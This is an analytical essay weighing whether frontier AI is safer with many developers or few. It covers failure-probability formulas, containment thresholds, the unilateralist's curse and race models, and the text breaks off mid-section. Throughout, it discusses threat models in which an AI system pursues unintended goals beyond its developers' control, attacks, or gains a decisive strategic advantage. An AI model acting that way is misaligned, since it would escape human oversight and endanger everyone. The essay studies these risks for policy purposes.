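# Is AI safer with many near-frontier developers or few? The weakest-link and diversity arguments

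## What do the two arguments claim, and how crowded is the frontier?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and near-frontier systems trail the best of them by months rather than years. A handful of companies train frontier systems using enormous amounts of computing power, and people use them to write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. By late 2026, several companies in the United States and China had systems of comparable ability.

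Among people who think such systems could cause a catastrophe, there is a long-running disagreement about numbers. Is the world safer when many developers hold near-frontier AI, or when few do? The weakest-link argument favours few:

1. Each near-frontier developer holds, or will soon hold, a system that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Once one system starts to cause it, nobody else can reliably stop it.
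3. Developers differ in how careful they are, and the careful ones cannot make the careless ones behave.
4. So the least careful developer mainly sets the risk for everyone, and a larger crowd is more likely to contain a very careless one.

The diversity argument favours many:

1. Any developer's system may fail or fall into bad hands, and that includes the most careful developer's.
2. Other people who hold separate systems of comparable ability can detect the harm, resist it and repair it.
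3. Those separate systems mostly do not fail together.
4. So many comparable, separately held systems keep any one failure or actor from becoming decisive, and a world with few developers gives up that protection.

Both sides can agree that more developers will produce more failures, since each developer adds another chance of one. They disagree about the containment probability, which is the chance that other developers, defenders or institutions stop one system's failure before it becomes a catastrophe. If it is close to zero, the first serious failure almost certainly becomes a catastrophe, so the risk depends only on how many developers there are and how careless the worst of them is. If it is close to one, everyone else survives the damage a careless developer does, and the worse mistake would be to reduce the number of defenders.

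The diversity argument also requires the systems to be independent in more than ownership. Systems that share a method, supplier, data or environment can fail together (a common-cause failure), so fifty systems with the same hidden flaw may protect people no better than one.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

"Catastrophe" covers at least three different events here, and the best number of developers may not be the same for all of them.

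Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. The weakest-link argument applies most directly to this risk. A team can cause such an accident without malice, simply by skipping a test, so each additional team adds another place where one can happen. Rivals' systems help only if they are themselves under control and strong enough to counter the system that is not.

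For misuse, where people deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm, the number of developers matters less than the number of people with unrestricted access. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them. One such model may reach more would-be criminals than ten companies that screen their customers. How much harm follows depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing it.

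Power seizure is the use of AI by a developer, an official or a state to take control that others cannot contest. The usual worry is that one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Having more developers seems to reduce this risk, because a lead over several near-equals is hard to get and keep. The risk depends little on carelessness, since even the most careful laboratory could seize power, or a government could do so with that laboratory's system.

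In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asks for a world in which companies do not use AI to co-opt governments, governments do not use it to oppress or dominate, and no loss-of-control accident happens "anywhere on the planet". An obvious way to reduce one of these dangers can increase another. Confining frontier AI to two supervised laboratories reduces the number of places where an accident can start, but it also gives those laboratories, or whoever supervises them, the kind of lead needed to seize power.

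### How close the leaders are

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. When the company launched the fifth version on 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Those two companies held the top five places. Google's highest-scoring model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50.

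Three weeks later, on 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, five points more than GPT-6 Astra. That put it ahead of another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked higher. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives its score as 65 and the median for comparable models as 40.

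| Developer | Model | Index score | Date of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 17 November 2026 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 17 November 2026 |
| Moonshot (China), best open-weight developer | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 27 October 2026 |

Five index points separate the top three companies. The top score rose by seven points between late October and mid-November, so at that (probably unusual) pace the gap from first to third is a few weeks. The order also depends on the kind of task. Kan, Megalaa and two co-authors at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested recent models on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), they ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it poor at software engineering.

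Open-weight models are further behind, and how far depends heavily on the measure. On the fifth version of the index, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leader by 12 points, and Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Under the previous version, the gap was 3 points. The new version uses different tests, and 60% of it rests on private questions or held-out answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and says this gap has held for several years. That estimate is rough, but it places the best open-weight models near the frontier, and anyone with the hardware can run them.

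All these numbers describe only models that outsiders can test, and the real gaps could be larger if unreleased internal models were counted. They also measure ability, not how carefully a developer tests or guards its systems, which is what the weakest-link argument is about.

### A singleton or a multipolar world

The terms "singleton" and "multipolar", which name the two ends of this debate, come largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work includes *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which weighs the merits of different kinds of openness. A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, strong enough to suppress any threat to its position. That decision-maker could be a world government, a dictator or an AI system. In a multipolar world, several powers of comparable strength persist, and none can dictate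 to the rest.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that also promotes the Foresight Institute's grants for decentralised AI, points out that most real arrangements lie between these poles, such as a few nationalised projects or an array of companies and non-profits sharing their work. The essay lists the risks of each extreme. A multipolar world could spread dangerous biotechnology and hacking tools, face repeated takeover attempts and get stuck in races nobody wants. A unipolar one could lock in one group's values, attract ruthless people to the single seat of power and give attackers a single point of failure. Rivals who believe that one project is about to take over the world also have a reason to attack it first, so trying to build a singleton is dangerous even if the attempt would have failed.

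The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that multipolar outcomes are probably safer, starting with a thought experiment. Suppose each new superintelligent AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single system would probably not share them, but in a large population about a tenth of the systems would, and people might survive as the junior partner in a coalition with those systems, as small states do.

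A "ten per cent chance" becomes "a tenth of the population" only if the chances are independent. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, the outcome for the whole population again depends on a single chance. The pair themselves raise a different exception, which is that humans may die as bystanders if AI systems fight long wars with one another. They call their preference for many systems tentative.

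Their paper also contains a small model that helps in reading the index scores. Let the lag time (LT) be the head start of the first dangerous system over the second, the attack time (AT) how long the first needs to plan and carry out an attack, and the defence time (DT) how long the second needs to prepare a defence. The second system starts late and then has to prepare, so the first one wins, and the outcome is unipolar, when

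AT < LT + DT.

The time the systems take to become dangerous does not affect the inequality, because the model assumes it is the same for both. To illustrate the inequality, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to be months and both attack and defence to take days. With the probabilities they assign to that person's beliefs, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%. This figure is an illustration, not a forecast, and the model's assumptions favour a unipolar outcome: there are only two systems, the leader attacks as soon as it can, an unprepared defender always loses, and nobody bargains.

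Still, the model implies that a crowded frontier offers protection only if the lag between developers is short compared with the time an attack takes. A three-week lag is tiny by software industry standards, but it would be no protection against a system that needed three days to carry out its attack.

### From OpenAI's founding to "plural AI"

The diversity argument was part of the original case for OpenAI. An account of the company's beginnings quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), a post on Philip Greenspun's blog, describes a dinner at which the founders asked whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or many independent ones would be safer. They chose many, because the systems would check and balance each other. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) accordingly called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Copies published that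 week in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) end the phrase with "as is possible safely". Unlike the version on OpenAI's own site, that wording leaves room to stop distributing something if it is unsafe.

Musk and Altman, the co-chairs, explained the reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. In the extract that Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* reprints, Musk wanted AI to be an extension of each person's will rather than a large central intelligence separate from people. Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He worried about a single AI vastly stronger than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a villain got hold of it. An October 2026 Cheeky Pint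 interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, indicates that he still opposes a single superintelligence.

Within a week of OpenAI's founding, Alexander (2015) gave an early and very clear statement of the weakest-link argument in *Should AI Be Open?*. Alexander thought OpenAI should worry less about Dr. Evil, who at least has a working AI that does what he wants, than about "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first and doesn't worry about losing control. Skipping safety work is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any race that starts even. A careful team can win only with a head start, which it loses by publishing its research. Alexander concluded that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. He compared it to preventing a nuclear monopoly by mailing every household plans for a bomb that can be built from car parts and whose most common defect is exploding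 while it is being built.

He said he would be wrong if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. In that case, the world would have many roughly equal systems, the main question would be who controlled them, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. He feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from animal-level to superhuman ability within about a month.

His treatment of power seizure is the weakest part of the essay. He expected governments to break up any company that grew too strong, but that would not stop a government from seizing power itself. He also thought that even a corporate takeover would be far less bad than extinction.

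Late 2026 doesn't fit either of his two scenarios neatly. Progress has been very fast, from chatbots in 2024 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but several companies are still close together, much as in his slow scenario. Control has not been easy. In the 2026 essay on open weights, he writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the aims people intend.

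In that Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander also revises the old objection. In 2015 he had pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a frontier laboratory. But progress turned out to need huge computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't advance it much. He now calls himself neutral on open weights. If the leading closed systems are safe and the open ones are not, he reasons, the closed ones will have six months to warn people and prepare. This containment argument depends on the careful developers being ahead. He worries more about misuse, above all hacking and bioterrorism, and expects governments to clamp down after the first small disaster.

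A plan disputed in November 2026 also depends on a lead. Under what Alexander calls "plan C", the careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make the new system safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same plan as open national dominance, since in both cases a group decides that it is the good side and accelerates. Plan C also has a practical problem, because the lead it would use for safety work is currently a matter of weeks, if the published gaps are a fair guide.

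Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer born under a dictatorship in Egypt, makes the fullest recent case for the other side in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026). He contrasts a Singleton, in which the most trustworthy people are the first to build a single supremely powerful AI, with a Plural world, in which almost everyone has access to strong AI. He expects accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects in the Plural world, and accepts them. He argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments, so anyone who says AI is different bears the burden of proof.

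Naam's historical comparison supports his case less than he suggests. His precedents are the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, and no accident with a printing press could have been beyond recovery. Treating AI accidents as similar assumes a high containment probability, which is the point in dispute. The choice between Singleton and Plural also leaves out an option. Someone who fears the least careful developer might want ten developers under a common rule, meaning a limit or safety standard that binds them all. Naam does have a reply, since he regards the proposed cures for misuse as themselves a step towards totalitarianism, and a common rule does need an enforcer.

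In an interview that autumn, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he describes this protection more concretely. He thinks competition between several closed companies is already much less risky than a single laboratory, and that open weights add to the benefit. Wide access, he says, lets defenders secure their own sites. He would also like everyone in the field to use each other's AIs to check each other's AIs.

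When asked what evidence would change his preference, Naam said he would have to believe that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". "By itself" could mean without a person using it to do harm, in which case tests on a single system could change his mind. It could also mean even with many comparable systems working against it, and then no test of a single system would be enough.

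## How does the number of developers change the chance that one of them fails?

Suppose that each of n developers has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe over the next few years, that their failures are independent, and that nobody can stop a failure once it starts. One developer avoids failure with probability 1 − p. All n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them fails is

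P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 5% with one developer, 22.6% with five and 40.1% with ten. This risk grows a little more slowly than the number of developers, because more than one may fail and a second catastrophe adds nothing if the first was final. When each developer's chance of failing is small, multiplying it by the number of developers gives a close estimate of the total risk.

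The machine-learning researcher David Krueger uses this arithmetic in *marginal risk is bs* to criticize judging a new AI system only by the danger it adds to what rivals already create. If ten companies each add 1% risk in a month, together they add about 10%, yet each can call its own share small. In a footnote he concedes that such sums overstate the danger, partly because developers use similar technology, so their failures are not independent. The report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) draws the same conclusion, with the same caveat, for cases where avoiding failure takes real caution.

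Developers differ in how careful they are, so each needs its own p, and the chance that at least one fails becomes one minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. With four careful developers at 1% each and a careless one at 20%, the total risk is 23.2%. It falls only to 21.6% if all four careful developers halve their risk, but to 13.5% if the careless one halves its risk, and to 3.9% if the careless one leaves the field. Each developer's contribution can be measured by converting its p into a hazard, −ln(1 − p), because hazards add. The careless developer accounts for 85% of the total hazard.

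The weakest-link argument, that the least careful developer mainly sets the risk, holds only when that developer is far worse than the rest. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 18.3%. Adding an eleventh with a 5% chance raises this only to 22.4%. A larger group is more likely to include an outlier that is far worse than the rest. If each developer has a one in ten chance of being very careless, the chance of having at least one such developer is 41% in a group of five and 65% in a group of ten.

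The formula assumes that each new developer adds its own full risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, distinguishes this case from one in which the industry's total hazard at a given research effort is fixed and each of N laboratories carries 1/N of it. Each extra laboratory adds to the danger if the hazard per laboratory is fixed, but if the industry's total is fixed, extra laboratories change the danger only by changing how hard everyone races.

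Gan's main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe with three laboratories at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example. If each laboratory carries a third of that hazard and the pace stays the same, the risk would be 37% with one laboratory and 90% with five. In the model, however, the pace changes with the number of laboratories, which may put less computing power into research as rivals join. Total risk still rises from one laboratory to five in the cases Gan calculates.

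Which version is closer to the truth probably depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the total computing power spent on training stronger systems, splitting that power among more companies changes little. If it comes from the number of separate teams that can skip a test or lose a model to thieves, every team counts. (Competition may also push p itself up, which is a separate mechanism.)

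### Weakest links and best shots

In economics, a public good is something that everyone can enjoy without using it up and that nobody can be shut out of, such as a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Each company pays the whole cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to do too little and rely on the others (free riding).

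That account fits goods that depend on everyone's total effort. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is the amount everyone ends up with, three simple rules are:

- Summation: X is the sum of all the xᵢ.
- Weakest link: X is the smallest xᵢ.
- Best shot: X is the largest xᵢ.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses a city's defences to illustrate three ways a system's reliability can depend on individual efforts. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of its builders, or whether the city falls may depend on the wall's lowest point. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest matters.

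Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than summed goods, and undersupply best-shot goods more than summed goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the pattern in experiments where participants moved in turn. Someone who shirks under the weakest-link rule lowers their own protection too, and nobody else can make up the difference. Varian shows that identical participants choose the right amount of effort under this rule, however many there are.

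When developers differ, the one that gains least from safety relative to its cost sets the level of safety for everyone, and a larger group will tend to include one that gains even less. In Varian's model, reliability falls as the group grows under the weakest-link rule and rises under summation. The main concern in the weakest-link argument should therefore be a developer that finds care unusually expensive or doesn't believe in the danger, rather than free riding.

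Different AI safety problems follow different rules. For loss of control, the repeated-risk formula is close to a weakest-link rule. Under a pure weakest-link rule, halving the four careful developers' risk would not reduce the total, but in the example it cuts the total by 1.6 points. Cornes (2007) calls such intermediate cases "weaker-link" goods. Finding a reliable way to control AI is a best-shot problem, since one laboratory's discovery could serve everyone, but getting every developer to adopt the discovery is a weakest-link problem.

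Misuse is closer to a pure weakest link, because attackers choose where to go. An accident can happen at any laboratory, but someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the capable enough system with the weakest safeguards, so a sixth careful company adds little to the risk of misuse. Some defences against misuse, though, are best-shot goods. For example, a good software patch protects everyone who installs it, whoever wrote it.

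Resisting a power seizure looks more like a summation problem, in which the outcome depends on the combined strength of everyone willing to oppose the leader. More developers of comparable strength help, but only if they would oppose the leader.

### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can also cause harm through a deliberate decision made in good faith. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group of well-meaning agents will take harmful steps too often if any one of them can act alone. Its historical examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not.

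In the model, an action has a true value V, which is the same whoever carries it out. Each of N agents estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one agent wrongly takes a harmful action with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N does so with probability

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the action is releasing a powerful model whose true value is −1, and developers' estimates of that value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer releases the model only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers, at least one releases it 58% of the time. The chance rises even though none of them is selfish and their estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome.

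The effect depends on how bad the action is compared with how much people disagree about it. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one of five developers releases the model is only 11%. This is somewhat reassuring, since few people will talk themselves into an obviously terrible idea. But estimates vary most for unprecedented disasters. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) observes that rare catastrophes leave little data, so different people's models give very different answers and the curse becomes stronger.

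Armstrong mainly argues that institutions often remove the curse without anyone thinking about it. A chemist who forwards a doubtful drug candidate can rely on years of later trials to catch its side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example that combines all three.

Assuming good intentions is clearly too generous to companies. Suppose each developer also earns a private profit worth 1 from the release, which exactly cancels the harm in its calculation. Each then has a 50% chance of releasing, and the chance that at least one of five developers does so is 97%.

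Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position become more reluctant to act alone. Under their assumptions about how good and bad projects are distributed, each of four agents should act only when its estimate of a project's value is above 1, not above zero. In the example, that would cut the chance of a harmful release by four developers from about 50% to about 9%. With a binding majority vote, five developers would wrongly approve the release only about 3% of the time. Requiring unanimity would let the most pessimistic member block something good, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the same curse in reverse.

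The paper itself partly concedes a historical objection. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who acted against prevailing opinion and were right, including the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. These cases don't transfer well to the release of model weights, because nobody can take back an open-weight model. Hospitals could have dropped Semmelweis's handwashing if it had failed, and Petrov showed restraint in the face of an irreversible step by declining to pass on a false missile warning. The objection does count against applying a rule of conformity to everything developers do, such as publishing evidence of a danger that their rivals would prefer to ignore.

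### How much containment would be enough?

So far every failure has been final. If c is the containment probability, p(1 − c) replaces p:

P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

How good must containment be before n developers are no more dangerous than one developer whose failures nobody can contain? Setting P equal to p and solving gives

c = 1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)]/p,

which is roughly 1 − 1/n when p is small. Five developers have about five times as many failures as one, so others must stop about four in five of them.

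| Developers | At least one failure, no containment (p = 5%) | At least one mistaken release (true value −1) | Containment needed to match one uncontained developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 29% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 58% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 82% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 97% | 0.95 |

With five developers, a containment probability of 0.5 leaves a risk of 11.9%, more than double the lone developer's 5%. A containment probability of 0.9 reduces the risk to 2.5%, half the lone developer's. The diversity argument therefore holds for accidents if the defence is very good, but not if it is only moderately good.

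All this is an illustration, not an estimate of anything. It assumes that:

- every developer has the same p, and p does not change as developers join;
- failures are independent, and a flaw that causes one does not also disable the systems meant to contain it;
- the lone developer gets no containment at all, although a government might stop some of its failures too;
- others either stop a failure completely or it becomes a catastrophe, with no partial damage;
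- nobody learns from a failure that others stopped.

The assumption about the lone developer makes having several developers look safer by comparison. If outside institutions could stop half of a single developer's failures, five developers would need a containment probability of about 0.9, rather than 0.8, to be as safe as one.

Assuming that no one learns from earlier failures overstates the risk of having many developers. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify that their systems are safe, discusses a similar calculation for many AI systems inside one deployment. It rejects using the simple chance that at least one system causes a disaster, because developers who catch one attempt will guard against the next. The risk therefore depends on whether an attempt succeeds before anyone catches one.

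Suppose that the first contained failure teaches all developers enough to prevent any more. The risk is then (1 − c) multiplied by the chance of at least one failure, so it can't exceed 1 − c however many developers there are. At p = 5%, this barely changes the thresholds, which fall from 0.80 to 0.78 for five developers and from 0.90 to 0.88 for ten. Learning matters far more when failures are common. With ten developers, p = 20% and c = 0.5, perfect learning reduces the risk from 65% to 45%. Real learning would be slower and less complete, and developers can learn only from contained failures they know about.

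The diversity argument also claims that c itself rises as developers join, which the formula leaves open. To keep the risk from rising, a sixth developer as careful as the first five has to reduce the share of failures that get through by about a sixth, for example by raising c from 0.80 to 0.83. That may be plausible for a capable newcomer that takes defence seriously. But if the careless developer at 20% joins four careful ones that had no containment, its arrival would have to enable the group to stop more than four in five of all failures, including its own, to keep the risk where it was.

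### Draws from an urn, or a race to a threshold?

In December 2024, the research organisation Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In a comment, the AI governance researcher Aaron Scher argued that the paper had missed an important reason to merge. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are systems that share human aims and others are systems that do not. More projects mean more draws, and one bad draw could be enough to cause catastrophe. He would prefer a tightly controlled process for inspecting each ball and using the good ones to improve the contents of the urn before anyone draws again.

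The urn argument is the repeated-risk formula with c close to zero. Scher notes that it differs from the unilateralist's curse because it doesn't require disagreement. Five developers with identical beliefs still make five draws. He applies the same reasoning to theft. A thief might have a 50% chance of stealing the model from one central project. With three separate projects, the thief's effort would be spread more thinly, so the chance for each might fall to 33%, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to 70%.

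Scher says his argument depends on offence being easier than defence, so that equally equipped attackers would defeat humanity's defenders. Some of his evidence for this is weak. He mentions that about 8% of US presidents have been assassinated in office, which shows that determined attackers can kill one well-guarded person. But this is little evidence that they could defeat a whole society, and the United States survived each assassination.

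Members of the Forethought team replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe. One of them suggested that "one good apple saves the bunch" is as plausible as one bad apple spoiling it. The outcome depends heavily on which of Hirshleifer's rules applies. If five projects each have an independent 40% chance of solving the control problem, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds but a 1% chance that all five do. The same team member thought that the good-apple rule holds at current levels of AI ability and will for a few more years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

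Another objection is that the number of developers hardly matters, because only the first system to cross some threshold of ability counts. A reader put it to Krueger in a reply to *marginal risk is bs*. Imagine developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first such AI decides the outcome, since a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. The chance of disaster is then 90% of the chance that anyone builds one, so it is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. Most of that risk is already present with one developer. If somebody is certain to cross the threshold, the number of developers makes no difference. With a 5% chance of failing to make the system safe, for example, the risk is 5% whether there are one, five or ten developers. Krueger accepted the correction,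 though he noted that his simpler sum works better when the risks are small.

This objection assumes that nobody can stop a failure by the first system, and that a safe first system stops every later failure. The second assumption is hard to believe if the leaders are weeks apart. Scher doubts that having a safe system three months before someone else builds a dangerous one would help much. To stop every later failure, the first system would have to block all its rivals or defend against anything they might build. That comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, so anyone who takes comfort from the threshold case also has to accept a serious risk of power seizure.

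The number of developers can also matter if careless developers are faster, like Alexander's Dr. Amoral, because the first to cross the threshold is then more likely to be careless than a randomly chosen developer. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models an AI race, found that larger groups need regulation over a wider range of conditions because they are more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Suppose again that one developer in ten is careless, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it finishes first, and that the others have a 1% chance. If speed is unrelated to care, the expected risk is 2.9% for a group of any size. If a careless developer always wins when there is one, the risk is 8.8% with five developers and 13.4% with ten.

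## Does competition make each developer less careful?

The calculations so far gave each developer a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe. But developers choose how careful to be, and their rivals' behavior affects that choice. If more competition leads all of them to skip more safety tests, adding developers increases the risk by more than the repeated-risk formula gives.

Economists and philosophers have studied how careful developers choose to be using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In most of their models, a developer with a rival is less careful than a developer alone. Researchers disagree about what happens with more than two developers, and much of that disagreement comes from an assumption about who is harmed when a developer cuts corners.

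### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

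A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Only the winner can cause a disaster here, so adding teams doesn't add draws from Scher's urn. It can change the danger only by changing how the teams behave. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

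The calculation is shortest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Every team then chooses the same s and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is that, if the team was going to win anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. That costs ε/n. The gain and cost balance when

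s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this number is above 1. As more teams join, the gain from a shortcut stays the same but its expected cost shrinks, because a team suffers from its own shortcut only if it wins. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

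| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. Adding teams then reduces the danger in only one case, when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Strong teams expect to win without shortcuts, so only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

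When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more teams join. Today's frontier looks more like this case, since each company can judge roughly from benchmark scores how close its rivals' released models are. When skill matters, adding teams also does the most harm in this case.

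### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Teams in Armstrong's model give up safety to improve their place in the race, but the model doesn't include a budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does.

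They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though each expects that achieving AGI would leave it worse off than if nobody did.

That can be rational. Imagine that winning safely is worth 1 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −1 to every firm, and any AGI built under current conditions has a 60% chance of causing one. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it with the same odds, staying out gives the firm −0.6, which is worse. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits firms whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well try to win. This reasoning could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it as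 fast as they can, and why they might sincerely want rules that slow everyone down.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it may also make AGI safer, because each firm has enough for both safety and speed. A shortage of computing power could therefore make a small group of developers less careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on doom reverses once the market passes the critical size.

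In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) takes the argument for racing further. If a catastrophe causes a loss of L instead of 1, the firm in the example gets 0.4 − 0.6L by winning and −0.6L by letting its rival win. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so winning is better by 0.4 however large L is, and a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". It widens as L grows, because deployment brings an expected loss in more cases while players' decisions about when to deploy stay the same. Tan therefore expects that even a smaller AI disaster would fail to slow the race.

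This cancellation holds only if the chance of catastrophe is exactly the same whether or not the firm waits. If waiting lowers that chance from 60% to 59%, perhaps because the rival uses the extra time to finish a test, the firm should wait whenever a catastrophe would harm it more than 40 times as much as the prize would benefit it. That threshold seems low when the catastrophe is human extinction and the prize is a company's profits. Tan discusses a paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players can settle on mutual restraint once the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference between their result and his to timing, because their players choose before the race begins, while his assume that a rival is already accelerating.

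### Why a third developer might help

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concludes that two competitors are worse than one, but that further competitors make everyone more careful. The paper starts from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity, but he later accepted a chance of up to about three in a million.

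In his model, each of N players chooses how few restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger. All players face the same hidden limit, and if any player goes past it, everyone suffers a catastrophe and loses 1. Otherwise the players compete for a prize. A player's chance of winning depends on how strong its technology is compared with everyone else's, and α measures how much an advantage counts. Player i values the prize at πᵢ.

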